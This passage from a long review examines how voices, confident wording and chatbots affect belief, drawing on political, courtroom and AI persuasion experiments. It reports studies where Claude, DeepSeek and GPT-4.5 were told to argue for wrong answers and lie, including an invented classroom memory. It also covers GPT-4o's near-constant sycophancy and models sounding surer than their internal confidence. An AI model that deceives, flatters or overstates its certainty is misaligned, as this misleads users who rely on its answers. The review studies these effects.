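The finding agrees with Klofstad and Anderson's policy experiment. In both, researchers changed the voice, measured opinions and found no overall difference. The experiments that did find an effect measured hypothetical votes and impressions of the speaker. A voice could still help a campaign in ways that the phone experiment did not measure. For example, it might keep people on the line, which the experiment did not test because its participants had already agreed to take part.

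### Voices that sound like the listener's

A campaign that uses synthetic speech could match the voice to each listener. Software can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, studied whether people find a voice more persuasive when it resembles their own, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC research*. Her team measured timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and loudness.

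In recordings from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, investors were more likely to finance a project when the entrepreneur's voice sounded similar to their own. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, campaigns raised more money when the speaker's voice was closer to the average voice of the target population. Neither comparison shows that timbre caused the result, since people who sound alike may also share an accent, a background or a way of talking about business.

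Hyun then ran four experiments with advertisements, in which participants trusted speakers more when the voice resembled their own or sounded familiar. These experiments are better evidence of an effect on trust, but none of the studies measured political opinions. The phone-call and policy experiments are a reason not to assume that a more appealing voice would change those opinions.

Synthetic voices can also be hard to recognise. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* describes a survey experiment in which 4,100 American adults received recordings or transcripts of scam calls. People who often used AI were no better at identifying AI voices than people who had never used it. The caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other factor the researchers examined, whether or not people thought the caller was human. Complying with a scam differs from agreeing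 with a policy, since someone may hand over a bank code out of fear without changing any opinion.

### Speaking with a chatbot or reading its replies

Spoken conversations with a chatbot can change political opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Some then talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers either told the model to maintain one of these two views or gave it no position. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI.

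Both assigned positions moved opinions in the intended direction, even though the researchers had not told the model to persuade anyone. The shift was larger when the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough. It also moved people that way when it had no assigned position, which suggests it already leaned towards that view.

The team also found that the model was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, flattering people or softening disagreement to avoid challenging them. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much their opinions changed. Like a deep voice, a pleasant manner may make a better impression without making the argument more convincing.

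All the conversations with the model were spoken, so the experiment can't show whether speech persuades more than text. Frantzi and colleagues call the evidence on that question sparse. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes both formats, and in each, people's beliefs shifted more after talking with an AI persuader than after a control conversation. But the audio group had only 24 people, too few to detect a modest difference between the formats, and they could also read a transcript during the conversation.

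## Confident wording and its effect on belief

Many chatbot replies are written, so they can convey confidence only through their wording. "Crime has doubled" and "crime may have doubled" describe the same increase, but the first expresses more confidence.

### Why people believe confident speakers

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that certain stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

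Suppose two advisers expect the same ten stocks to rise, but one gives each stock a 70% chance and the other gives it 95%. Seven of them rise. Both advisers were right about the same stocks, so neither has shown more knowledge. The first was perfectly calibrated, while the second was overconfident, because nine or ten stocks should have risen if each had a 95% chance.

The students' preference seems to come from misjudging the advisers' records. An adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many of the adviser's predictions they thought had come true. Price and Stone attribute this to the confidence heuristic.

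Listeners can reasonably treat confidence as a sign of being right when being wrong hurts the speaker. For example, a speaker might gain 10 points of reputation by sounding certain instead of hedging, but lose 50 points if the claim proves false. With a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 10 points, which cancels out the gain. Sounding certain therefore benefits the speaker only when the claim is more than 80% likely to be true, and listeners can take the speaker's certainty as evidence that it is. In general, if the gain is *G* and the loss is *L*, sounding certain benefits the speaker when the probability of being right is greater than 1 − *G*/*L*.

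If the loss from a mistake falls below 10 points, speakers do best by sounding certain about everything, and listeners learn nothing from their confidence. The expected loss also shrinks when listeners are unlikely to discover the mistake. Someone who recommends a restaurant to a friend will soon hear how the meal was, but a candidate who predicts a tax cut's effects over the next ten years may have left office before anyone can check. A chatbot loses nothing when it is wrong, although its developer may lose customers.

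Some listeners seem not to take confidence as a sign of expertise. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to see it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed predictable. The researchers found this pattern with forecasts about finance, products and sport. Advisers could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, provided that they varied it more between predictions, which made them appear able to tell which predictions were more certain.

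### Politicians and experts who admit doubt

A politician who admits doubt could seem weak or honest. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *The Political Consequences of Communicating Uncertainty*, tested this with global warming, a subject on which American politicians differ in certainty as well as opinion. They examined quotations that an advocacy group had collected from members of Congress who denied or questioned climate change. About 42% of the quotations on whether warming was happening or what caused it expressed high certainty, and the rest acknowledged some doubt.

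In the first experiment, 1,814 American adults each chose between two invented candidates four times. A table listed each candidate's party, gender, education and view of global warming, all of which the researchers varied at random. A candidate could be extremely or somewhat sure that warming was happening, extremely or somewhat sure that it wasn't, or undecided.

Across three experiments, Tingley and Tomz found that admitting uncertainty about global warming would not hurt politicians and might help them. One likely reason is that voters preferred candidates who were as sure as they were, and almost half of the voters in the first experiment were not extremely sure either way. Candidates also gained 18 to 24 percentage points of support among voters who shared their view of whether warming was happening. By comparison, Democratic voters favoured their own party's candidates by 14 points,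 and Republican voters favoured theirs by 16.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Dumitrescu and colleagues, in which a visible lack of confidence could reduce a candidate's support. But a candidate can say "I'm only somewhat sure" in a steady voice. The voters in the first global warming experiment read about the candidates' certainty without seeing or hearing them. They also chose between candidates, so their choices don't show whether a candidate's certainty changed anyone's belief about the climate.

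Intellectual humility, an awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge, can also help a politician's image. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Politicians who communicate with humility are more likely to get votes* describes an experiment in which 843 people rated the warmth and competence of fictional politicians.

Scientists may gain more trust from a reputation for humility than from trying to sound humble. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 people. Participants trusted intellectually humble scientists more and were more likely to believe their findings, according to Neuroscience News' *Public Trust in Scientists Grows with Intellectual Humility*. But the results were mixed when scientists tried to express humility directly.

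The way a speaker expresses doubt also affects trust. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns review earlier experiments in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* in which describing uncertainty in words reduced trust in a statistic and its source, while giving a numerical range did not. A range such as "between 85% and 95%" may suggest that the speaker knows how large the uncertainty is. People react worst when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts.

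In December 2020, researchers showed 2,165 British adults figures on the safety or effectiveness of a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine. Some people saw a single estimate and others saw the same estimate with a range around it. The range did not significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to have the vaccine. When the researchers then gave everyone worse figures that still fell within the range, people who had seen the range reacted less negatively.

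### Claude against paid human persuaders

In most of these studies, people judged a speaker or a statistic but could not reply. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) examines live text conversations in which both sides could earn money. The main experiment, on 10 February 2025, involved 1,242 Americans, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders.

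Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were general knowledge, such as whether Charles Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as "New Tasmania" for the country southeast of Australia. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned quiz takers to work alone, with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, they also randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Persuaders knew which answer was right, except on the forecasts, where they saw a recent trend. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. All participants received £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most successful human persuaders received another £10.

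Claude's instructions described the quiz as a consensual game in which lying was acceptable. When Claude had to argue that Darwin had not sailed on the *Beagle*, it named Captain Cook's ship, the *Endeavour*, and said it remembered studying this in a history class.

The main measure was compliance, the share of questions on which a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for. Someone who ignored the persuader would still comply about half the time, because the persuader argued for right and wrong answers equally often.

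| Result | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Compliance when the persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Compliance when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

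People who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it told the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it lied. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points. Claude's advantage over humans in truthful persuasion is less certain than its advantage in deception, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded 12 very easy questions.

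Claude also made people surer of their answers. Quiz takers reported an average confidence of 66.5% when working alone and 78.9% with Claude. But those with Claude got only about 69% of answers right, since its help and its lies roughly cancelled out. They were therefore about 10 points overconfident.

Being mistaken for a human doesn't explain Claude's success, because 91% of its partners correctly identified it as an AI. About half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied no less than those who guessed correctly.

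Claude's advantage over humans in compliance shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 by the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right answer, compliance fell by about 0.5 points per question, which was not statistically significant. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, and compliance then fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

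This suggests that people discounted Claude's advice once they had caught it arguing for something false. They may also have tired of its style. When the researchers used a newer Claude model to count repetitive habits of speech in each conversation, they found an average of 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for humans.

In a follow-up with 559 people, the persuader was DeepSeek v3, and questions about money and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. The team had no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first study on the question types both studies shared. DeepSeek had no significant advantage overall (62.6% against 59.3%), but it was better at getting people to choose wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker evidence than the Claude result because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

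The version of Claude dates from October 2024 and DeepSeek v3 from December 2024. Liu and colleagues later revised their paper, but its results still describe models about two years old.

### What the transcripts can explain

To find out why Claude was more persuasive, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words in the conversations. Hedges weaken a claim ("maybe"), boosters strengthen it ("deeply") and maximizers make it absolute ("completely"). They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

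In the model, the indirect effect is the part of Claude's advantage explained by its use of a given kind of word. It equals how much more often Claude used those words than human persuaders did, multiplied by the average rise in compliance with each additional use.

Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than humans, and each additional maximizer per 100 words predicted 10.40 points more compliance. The indirect effect is about 1.5 points, or a fifth of the 7.6-point gap between Claude and the human persuaders. The table compares this with the other features. (Some products differ slightly from the indirect effects because of rounding.)

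| Feature | Claude compared with humans | Change in compliance per unit | Indirect effect, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers per 100 words | +0.15 | +10.40 | 1.53 (0.77 to 2.77) |
| Boosters per 100 words | −0.46 | −0.10 | 0.05 (−0.77 to 0.94) |
| Hedges per 100 words | −0.60 | +0.67 | −0.41 (−1.19 to 0.32) |
| Total words | +622 | +0.011 | 6.54 (−0.02 to 12.20) |

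Claude hedged less than people did and also used fewer boosters, which are words that express certainty. Neither hedging nor boosters predicted compliance, so neither can account for the gap in this analysis.

When the researchers put all the features into one model, along with how positive the language was, the indirect effect was 1.4 points for maximizers and 4.8 points for length, but only the effect for maximizers was statistically significant. The estimate for length is much less certain. Its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9, so length may explain none of the gap or all of it. Maximizers are the best-supported explanation in this analysis, but not necessarily the most important one.

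The effect attributed to maximizers also seems too large for so few words. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, or 700 over the whole quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words comes to about one additional "completely" or "totally" in ten conversations. It seems unlikely that one word had such an effect, and more likely that it tends to appear in messages that persuade for other reasons. Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may be a proxy for something the study did not measure.

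The link between maximizers and compliance is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly decide how many maximizers each person read. They did randomly decide who talked with Claude, so they can say that Claude caused the greater use of maximizers.

Agreement could also lead to emphatic wording, rather than result from it. Claude's instructions told it to adapt its style to its partner's tone. In one conversation about who painted *The Scream*, it was the quiz taker who wrote "absolutely". If people who already agree write emphatically and Claude copies them, maximizers will be more common in conversations where people comply, even if the words persuade nobody. The instructions also told Claude not to give disclaimers, so it may write differently in ordinary use.

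The word lists are also crude. The eight maximizers don't include "definitely", which Claude used three times in a short conversation about New Zealand. The boosters include "right", so the "right" in Claude's description of New Zealand as "down and to the right" of Australia would count as a booster.

The DeepSeek results are another reason for caution. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. The analysis again linked maximizers to more compliance, by 1.6 points, and this time it also linked boosters to an increase of 1.0 point. But something else about DeepSeek's messages seems to have made them less persuasive. In a 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage.

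### Changing only the tone

Researchers can avoid these problems by writing the same answer in several tones and randomly assigning readers to each. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, did this with 304 American adults. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, using a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree). They then read an AI's response and could move the slider again.

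The responses came in three levels of confidence:

- **Low:** the response included hedges, such as "I'm not sure" or "it is not clear".
- **Medium:** it stated its answer plainly, with neither hedges nor declarations of certainty.
- **High:** it included phrases such as "undoubtedly" or "I can confidently say".

The researchers also varied the amount of detail. A brief response had one source and one key fact, while a detailed one had at least two of each, plus statistics. They used a language model to change the tone while keeping the content the same.

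The study measured changes in belief in two ways. "Belief shift" is how far someone moved towards the AI's position, and "belief switch" is whether they changed sides. If the AI supports a claim and a reader's belief in it rises from 60 to 75, the shift is 15 points and there is no switch. A rise from 40 to 55 is also a 15-point shift, but the reader has switched sides.

Plain, medium-confidence responses changed beliefs the most, although the researchers had predicted that the effect would increase with confidence. The average shift was 10.6 points for hedged, low-confidence responses, 15.6 for medium and 13.2 for high. Medium and high confidence both shifted beliefs significantly more than low confidence, but only medium confidence made people significantly more likely to change sides.

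It is less certain that the medium tone was more persuasive than the high one, because the researchers' statistical models compared each of them only with the hedged tone. The safer conclusion is that hedging made the AI less persuasive and that adding "undoubtedly" to a plain statement did not help.

Wu and colleagues noticed that the model also used the plain tone by default, hedging only when asked. A developer who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need to make it sound more confident.

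These results are almost the reverse of those from the mediation analysis by Liu and colleagues, in which maximizers predicted compliance and hedges made no difference. The tasks differ, since Wu's participants read a single response and the quiz takers had a conversation. But Wu and colleagues changed the tone themselves, so their experiment is better evidence of the tone's effect.

Removing hedges and adding detail had effects of similar size. In the statistical model, plain wording increased the shift in belief by about 5.8 points compared with hedged wording, and more detail increased it by about 3.7. People's beliefs shifted more on facts than on opinions (15.4 against 10.9 points), and shifted less when they had started out with a strong belief.

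The experiment had no control group that answered twice without reading an AI's response, so some of the average shift of 10 to 16 points may have nothing to do with the AI. This doesn't affect the comparison between tones. The AI was right about every factual claim, so the results don't show whether a confident tone makes people believe a false one. About 85% of the participants had a university degree. If they were also unusually reflective, the work by Palmeira and Heath suggests that they would be more suspicious of high confidence than most people.

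A confident tone may also make readers less likely to report mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 Americans an image and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether something in it was morally acceptable. Each person saw only one example. In some examples the reasoning was sound, and in others the researchers had removed a necessary step or added a contradiction or an invented detail.

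They also varied the tone at random. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" and "without doubt". These labels don't quite match those of Wu and colleagues, whose medium tone had no hedges.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the AI's verdict and how much they would trust it to make similar judgments. The table shows these results alongside the belief shifts from the other experiment.

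| Measure | Hedged | Neutral or medium | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, in points (Wu and colleagues) | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Reported an error (Park and colleagues) | 50.4% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Agreement with the verdict, 1–7 (Park and colleagues) | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
| Trust in the AI, 1–7 (Park and colleagues) | 2.56 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

Readers of the confident version were less likely to report an error, but their agreement with the AI and trust in it weren't significantly higher. They may have read less carefully, or they may have noticed a problem and given the AI the benefit of the doubt, but a yes-or-no question can't distinguish these explanations.

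People who missed an error agreed with the AI more than those who caught one (4.08 against 3.30) and trusted it more (3.12 against 1.99). This doesn't prove that missing the error raised their trust, because people also look for faults in conclusions they dislike. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of people reported an error if the AI's verdict matched the accepted answer, compared with 27% if it didn't.

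Park and colleagues did not ask for participants' opinions beforehand, so they could not measure how much those opinions changed. Wu and colleagues measured that change but did not ask participants after each response whether they trusted the AI. Neither experiment shows whether the people whose opinions changed most also trusted the AI most. But a developer who tested a chatbot's tone only by asking users how much they trusted it could easily miss that a more confident version led them to report fewer of its mistakes.

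## What happens when a confident speaker is wrong

In most experiments on tone, listeners never find out whether the speaker was right. When they do, they can compare how sure the speaker sounded with what turned out to be true. A confident speaker who was wrong then risks losing more credibility than a hesitant one, but only if listeners make the comparison.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose two candidates for mayor make the same 20 factual claims. Ten are about the city's budget and ten are about the effects of a new parking scheme, which are harder to predict. Fifteen of the claims are true, but the candidates differ in how sure they say they are.

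| Claims | Right | Calibrated candidate's confidence | Overconfident candidate's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 about the budget | 9 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 about parking | 6 | 60% | 95% |
| All 20 | 15 (75%) | 75% on average | 95% on average |

To measure calibration, researchers can group a speaker's claims by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ *w* × |*c* − *a*|

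Here *c* is a level of confidence, *a* is the percentage of claims at that level that are right, and *w* is the share of all the speaker's claims made at that level. Σ means adding up the results for every level. The calibrated candidate's error is 0.5 × |90 − 90| + 0.5 × |60 − 60| = 0. The overconfident candidate uses only one level, so her error is |95 − 75| = 20 percentage points.

A candidate who said "75%" about all 20 claims would also have an error of 0, but voters couldn't tell which claims to doubt. Confidence is most useful when it is also higher for right claims than for wrong ones, a property researchers call discrimination.

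Voters don't do this calculation, and politicians seldom give percentages. Voters are more likely to notice when a candidate was certain about something that turned out to be false.

### Witnesses who make a mistake

Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues tested how people react to a witness's errors in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In two of the versions, the witness also gave the wrong time for when a thief had left the victim's room.

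Students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when the witness made no error, but less credible when the witness made one. An uncertain prosecution witness who made an error was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none. The experiment had only about 12 students per version, but a second experiment gave a similar result.

In that experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, the participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants found the uncertain witness more credible. Since both witnesses had made a mistake, the number of errors can't explain the reversal.

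In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reported two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. They concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn how well a particular witness's confidence matches that witness's accuracy. After that, the witness's credibility depends on whether the witness was justified in believing the testimony. A candidate who repeats an official crime figure that the police later correct may therefore lose less credibility than one who made up a figure.

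Judging calibration takes attention. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other only when right. Adults later believed the better-calibrated witness, unless the researchers had distracted them. Distracted adults believed the witness who was always confident, as did five- and six-year-olds.

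### Confident speakers get checked less

The witness experiments showed participants the error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when people have to pay to learn of an error or cannot learn of it at all.

Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, received advice and could then revise their guesses. Better guesses gave them a better chance of winning $100. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and how sure the adviser claimed to be (about 95% or about 30%). They measured persuasiveness as how far a participant's guess moved, divided by the gap between the first guess and the advice. Someone who guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 165 moved 15 of the 20 pounds, for a score of 0.75.

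In the first study, 184 people learned the right answers for free. Among advisers who repeatedly got the weight wrong, the confident ones were rated less credible than the unsure ones (2.2 against 2.8). Accurate advisers averaged 3.8. But the confident advisers who were wrong did not lose significantly more influence than the unsure ones. Persuasiveness depended on accuracy, and confidence made no significant difference.

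The second study randomly assigned 377 people to receive free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, the option to buy that feedback, or no feedback. The table shows the average persuasiveness scores.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference between confident and unsure advisers was statistically significant except when feedback was free. Without feedback, accurate and inaccurate advisers were about equally persuasive.

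When participants could buy feedback, 53% of those with an unsure adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence therefore made people less likely to discover that it was unjustified. Feedback was expensive, at half the maximum a participant could earn on a photograph. A voter who wants to check a candidate's crime figure has to spend time rather than money, and may decide that someone who sounds so sure isn't worth checking.

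### A confident manner is harder to disprove

An error may also hurt a speaker less if they showed confidence through their manner rather than their words. In the main experiment of *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between two possible partners for a quiz with a cash prize. Some read statements in which one man said he had done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the other said he had probably scored below average. Others watched short videos in which the men talked only about their backgrounds. One man spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other hunched forward and spoke softly.

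Participants then learned that both men had scored below average. The share who chose the confident man fell from 68% to 40% when he had expressed his confidence in words, but only from 69% to 67% when he had expressed it through his manner.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. The man in the video never said he did well, so his poor score did not contradict anything he had said. Across their experiments, a confident manner backfired only when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be false. A candidate can therefore benefit from a steady voice without making a claim that a rival could check and disprove, such as "crime has doubled."

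### Rivals, reporters and the next election

Don Moore, who worked on both of these studies, and Max Bazerman argue in *Leadership & overconfidence* (2022) that competition can encourage overconfidence. A political candidate's rival has every reason to point out the candidate's mistakes, but also a reason to sound surer than the candidate. If each tries to outdo the other, they end up in a confidence "arms race", and voters learn nothing from how sure they sound.

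Reporters can compare a candidate's promises with the results if the promises are specific. Moore and Bazerman point out that Joe Biden took less risk by promising to "build back better" after the pandemic than he would have by promising a particular rate of economic growth. At the next election, voters can more easily punish a politician for missing a target than for using a slogan that no statistic can contradict.

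One proposal is to penalize speakers for being wrong. A law whose supporters say it will pay for itself could include a clause that ends it if the savings don't appear. Similarly, the first leader of the British government's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy, promised to close it after two years if it had not returned ten times its cost. A speaker who doubts their own forecast has good reason to refuse such terms, so accepting them is better evidence of confidence than a firm voice.

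They also advise leaders to say confidently how uncertain something is. They describe research by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons in which advisers lost credibility when they claimed certainty about unpredictable events such as sports results. The most credible advice expressed confidence in a probability, as in "I'm confident there is an 85% chance".

Moore and Bazerman draw on laboratory research and historical examples but do not measure how many votes politicians lose when voters discover their errors. The loss could be small if voters care more about party or policy than about whether a forecast came true.

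### Why language models sound surer than they are

A language model can sound confident even when its internal probabilities indicate uncertainty. The model generates text one piece at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next piece. If a question has four options labelled A to D, researchers can read the probability of each letter and treat the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research finding that these probabilities can match accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions. But users usually see only the text, and a model can give an answer a probability of 46% and then write a fluent paragraph explaining why it is right.

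Scoring can discourage a model from expressing doubt. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that answering "I don't know" is never the best strategy under this rule. When the right answer is one of a limited number of options, at least one option has some chance of being right, so choosing it has an expected score above zero. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average.

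If a wrong answer loses one point, the same blind guess has an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so "I don't know" becomes the better choice. A model would then gain from answering only if it were more than 50% likely to be right.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the vast majority of current evaluations use right-or-wrong scoring. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two widely used multiple-choice tests, don't offer "I don't know" as an option. WildBench, which rates answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale, gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, but its guidelines give more to an answer with minor errors.

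These incentives matter because developers also use right-or-wrong scores as rewards during training. According to the same paper, training on people's preferences also rewards confident answers, whether or not they are correct. That would help explain the unhedged default tone that Wu and colleagues noticed.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) measured the effect of changing the reward. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The original model got only 22.3% of its answers right, yet it rarely declined to answer. They then trained it with a reward of one point for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and zero for a wrong answer.

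After this training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 40.2%. On GPQA, which tests advanced science, it declined 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. It mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell, but by less than 15%.

That reward has a weakness, since a model that never answered would receive the full reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the size of the reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

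These results show that training can change how often a model guesses. Qwen3-8B is more than a year old and much smaller than the strongest current models, so the results don't establish how well calibrated those models are. A model that has learned when to decline may still use the same firm tone for an answer that is 60% likely to be right as for one that is 99% likely.

### What users think a model knows

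Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's explanations convey its uncertainty to users. They recorded the internal confidence of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on 350 multiple-choice questions and of a version of GPT-4o on 336 trivia questions. They chose questions across a wide range of confidence levels, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants read the models' explanations of their answers, without seeing the internal confidence, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

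In the first of two experiments (301 participants in total), people read the models' normal explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers call the difference between users' confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence the "calibration gap". Users were also worse than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones, which the researchers call the "discrimination gap".

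In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to express low, medium or high confidence and to write explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when it was no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. So the models had useful information about their own uncertainty, and users could use it when the text conveyed it.

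The three models are now old, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The remedy depends on the internal probabilities being well calibrated and on developers wanting to share them. A campaign that instructs a chatbot to win votes has little reason to ask it to admit uncertainty.

### Assistants that are always wrong

Even if a chatbot's wording doesn't reveal its errors, users might learn from experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. In the third, 420 American students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then received advice on five of the questions and could change their answers.

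Some students discussed the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. Others saw only a static hint, in which "the LLM Assistant" named the supposedly correct answer without giving a reason. On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always recommended the right answer and an unhelpful one the wrong answer. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question.

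Each student's fifth question was one they had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. This time, every assistant recommended the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to it.

| Type of advice | Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Helpful | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Unhelpful | 21% | 48% |
| Static hint | Helpful | 25% | 19% |
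| Static hint | Unhelpful | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied far less on an assistant that had been wrong four times. But feedback also made them more vulnerable to the helpful assistant, which persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference.

Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, compared with 17% for static hints. A hint that says "The correct answer is" contains no hedge, so an unhedged claim alone can't explain why conversations persuaded more students. In conversation, the model could also give reasons, including invented ones, and respond to objections. The experiments did not vary how confident the model sounded, so they can't show how much its tone contributed.

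Students were easier to mislead when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, their average confidence on the final question was only 21% to 23%. With feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of them and the unhelpful one 61%. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

Students noticed some errors on their own. On the first four questions of the third experiment, in conversations without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it if it argued for the right answer, and 48% if it argued for the wrong one. But the students who resisted its false claims were no more suspicious of it on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students trusted their own answers enough to keep them, but not enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

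Trust in the AI also started high. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the AI persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it on the first question, compared with 50% for human advisers. On the final question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90%, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people gave human advisers less credit for being right because the advisers' explanations were often poor.

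These percentages are probably higher than they would be for political opinions. The questions had factual answers, most participants were students, and nobody earned money for being right. The researchers used only five short conversations and measured beliefs immediately afterwards. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where people could earn a bonus for accuracy, they complied with Claude less as the ten questions went on.

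### When errors restrain a speaker

An error reduces a speaker's influence only if listeners learn of it, hold the speaker responsible and hear from the speaker again. Candidates are more likely than chatbots to meet all three conditions.

A candidate's rivals have a reason to publicise a mistake, but a chatbot's user often has nobody to point one out, and may have asked because they couldn't judge the answer themselves. Jones and colleagues point out that some political questions never get a decisive answer, so the correction that helped their students may never come.

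Both candidates and AI systems can be hard to hold responsible when they are wrong. A candidate who promised economic growth can blame a world recession. After the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had used the unhelpful assistant correctly said it was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. They thought honest errors (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) were about equally likely. The cause matters because an assistant that is bad at physics may still be reliable on crime, while one instructed to mislead may not be reliable on anything.

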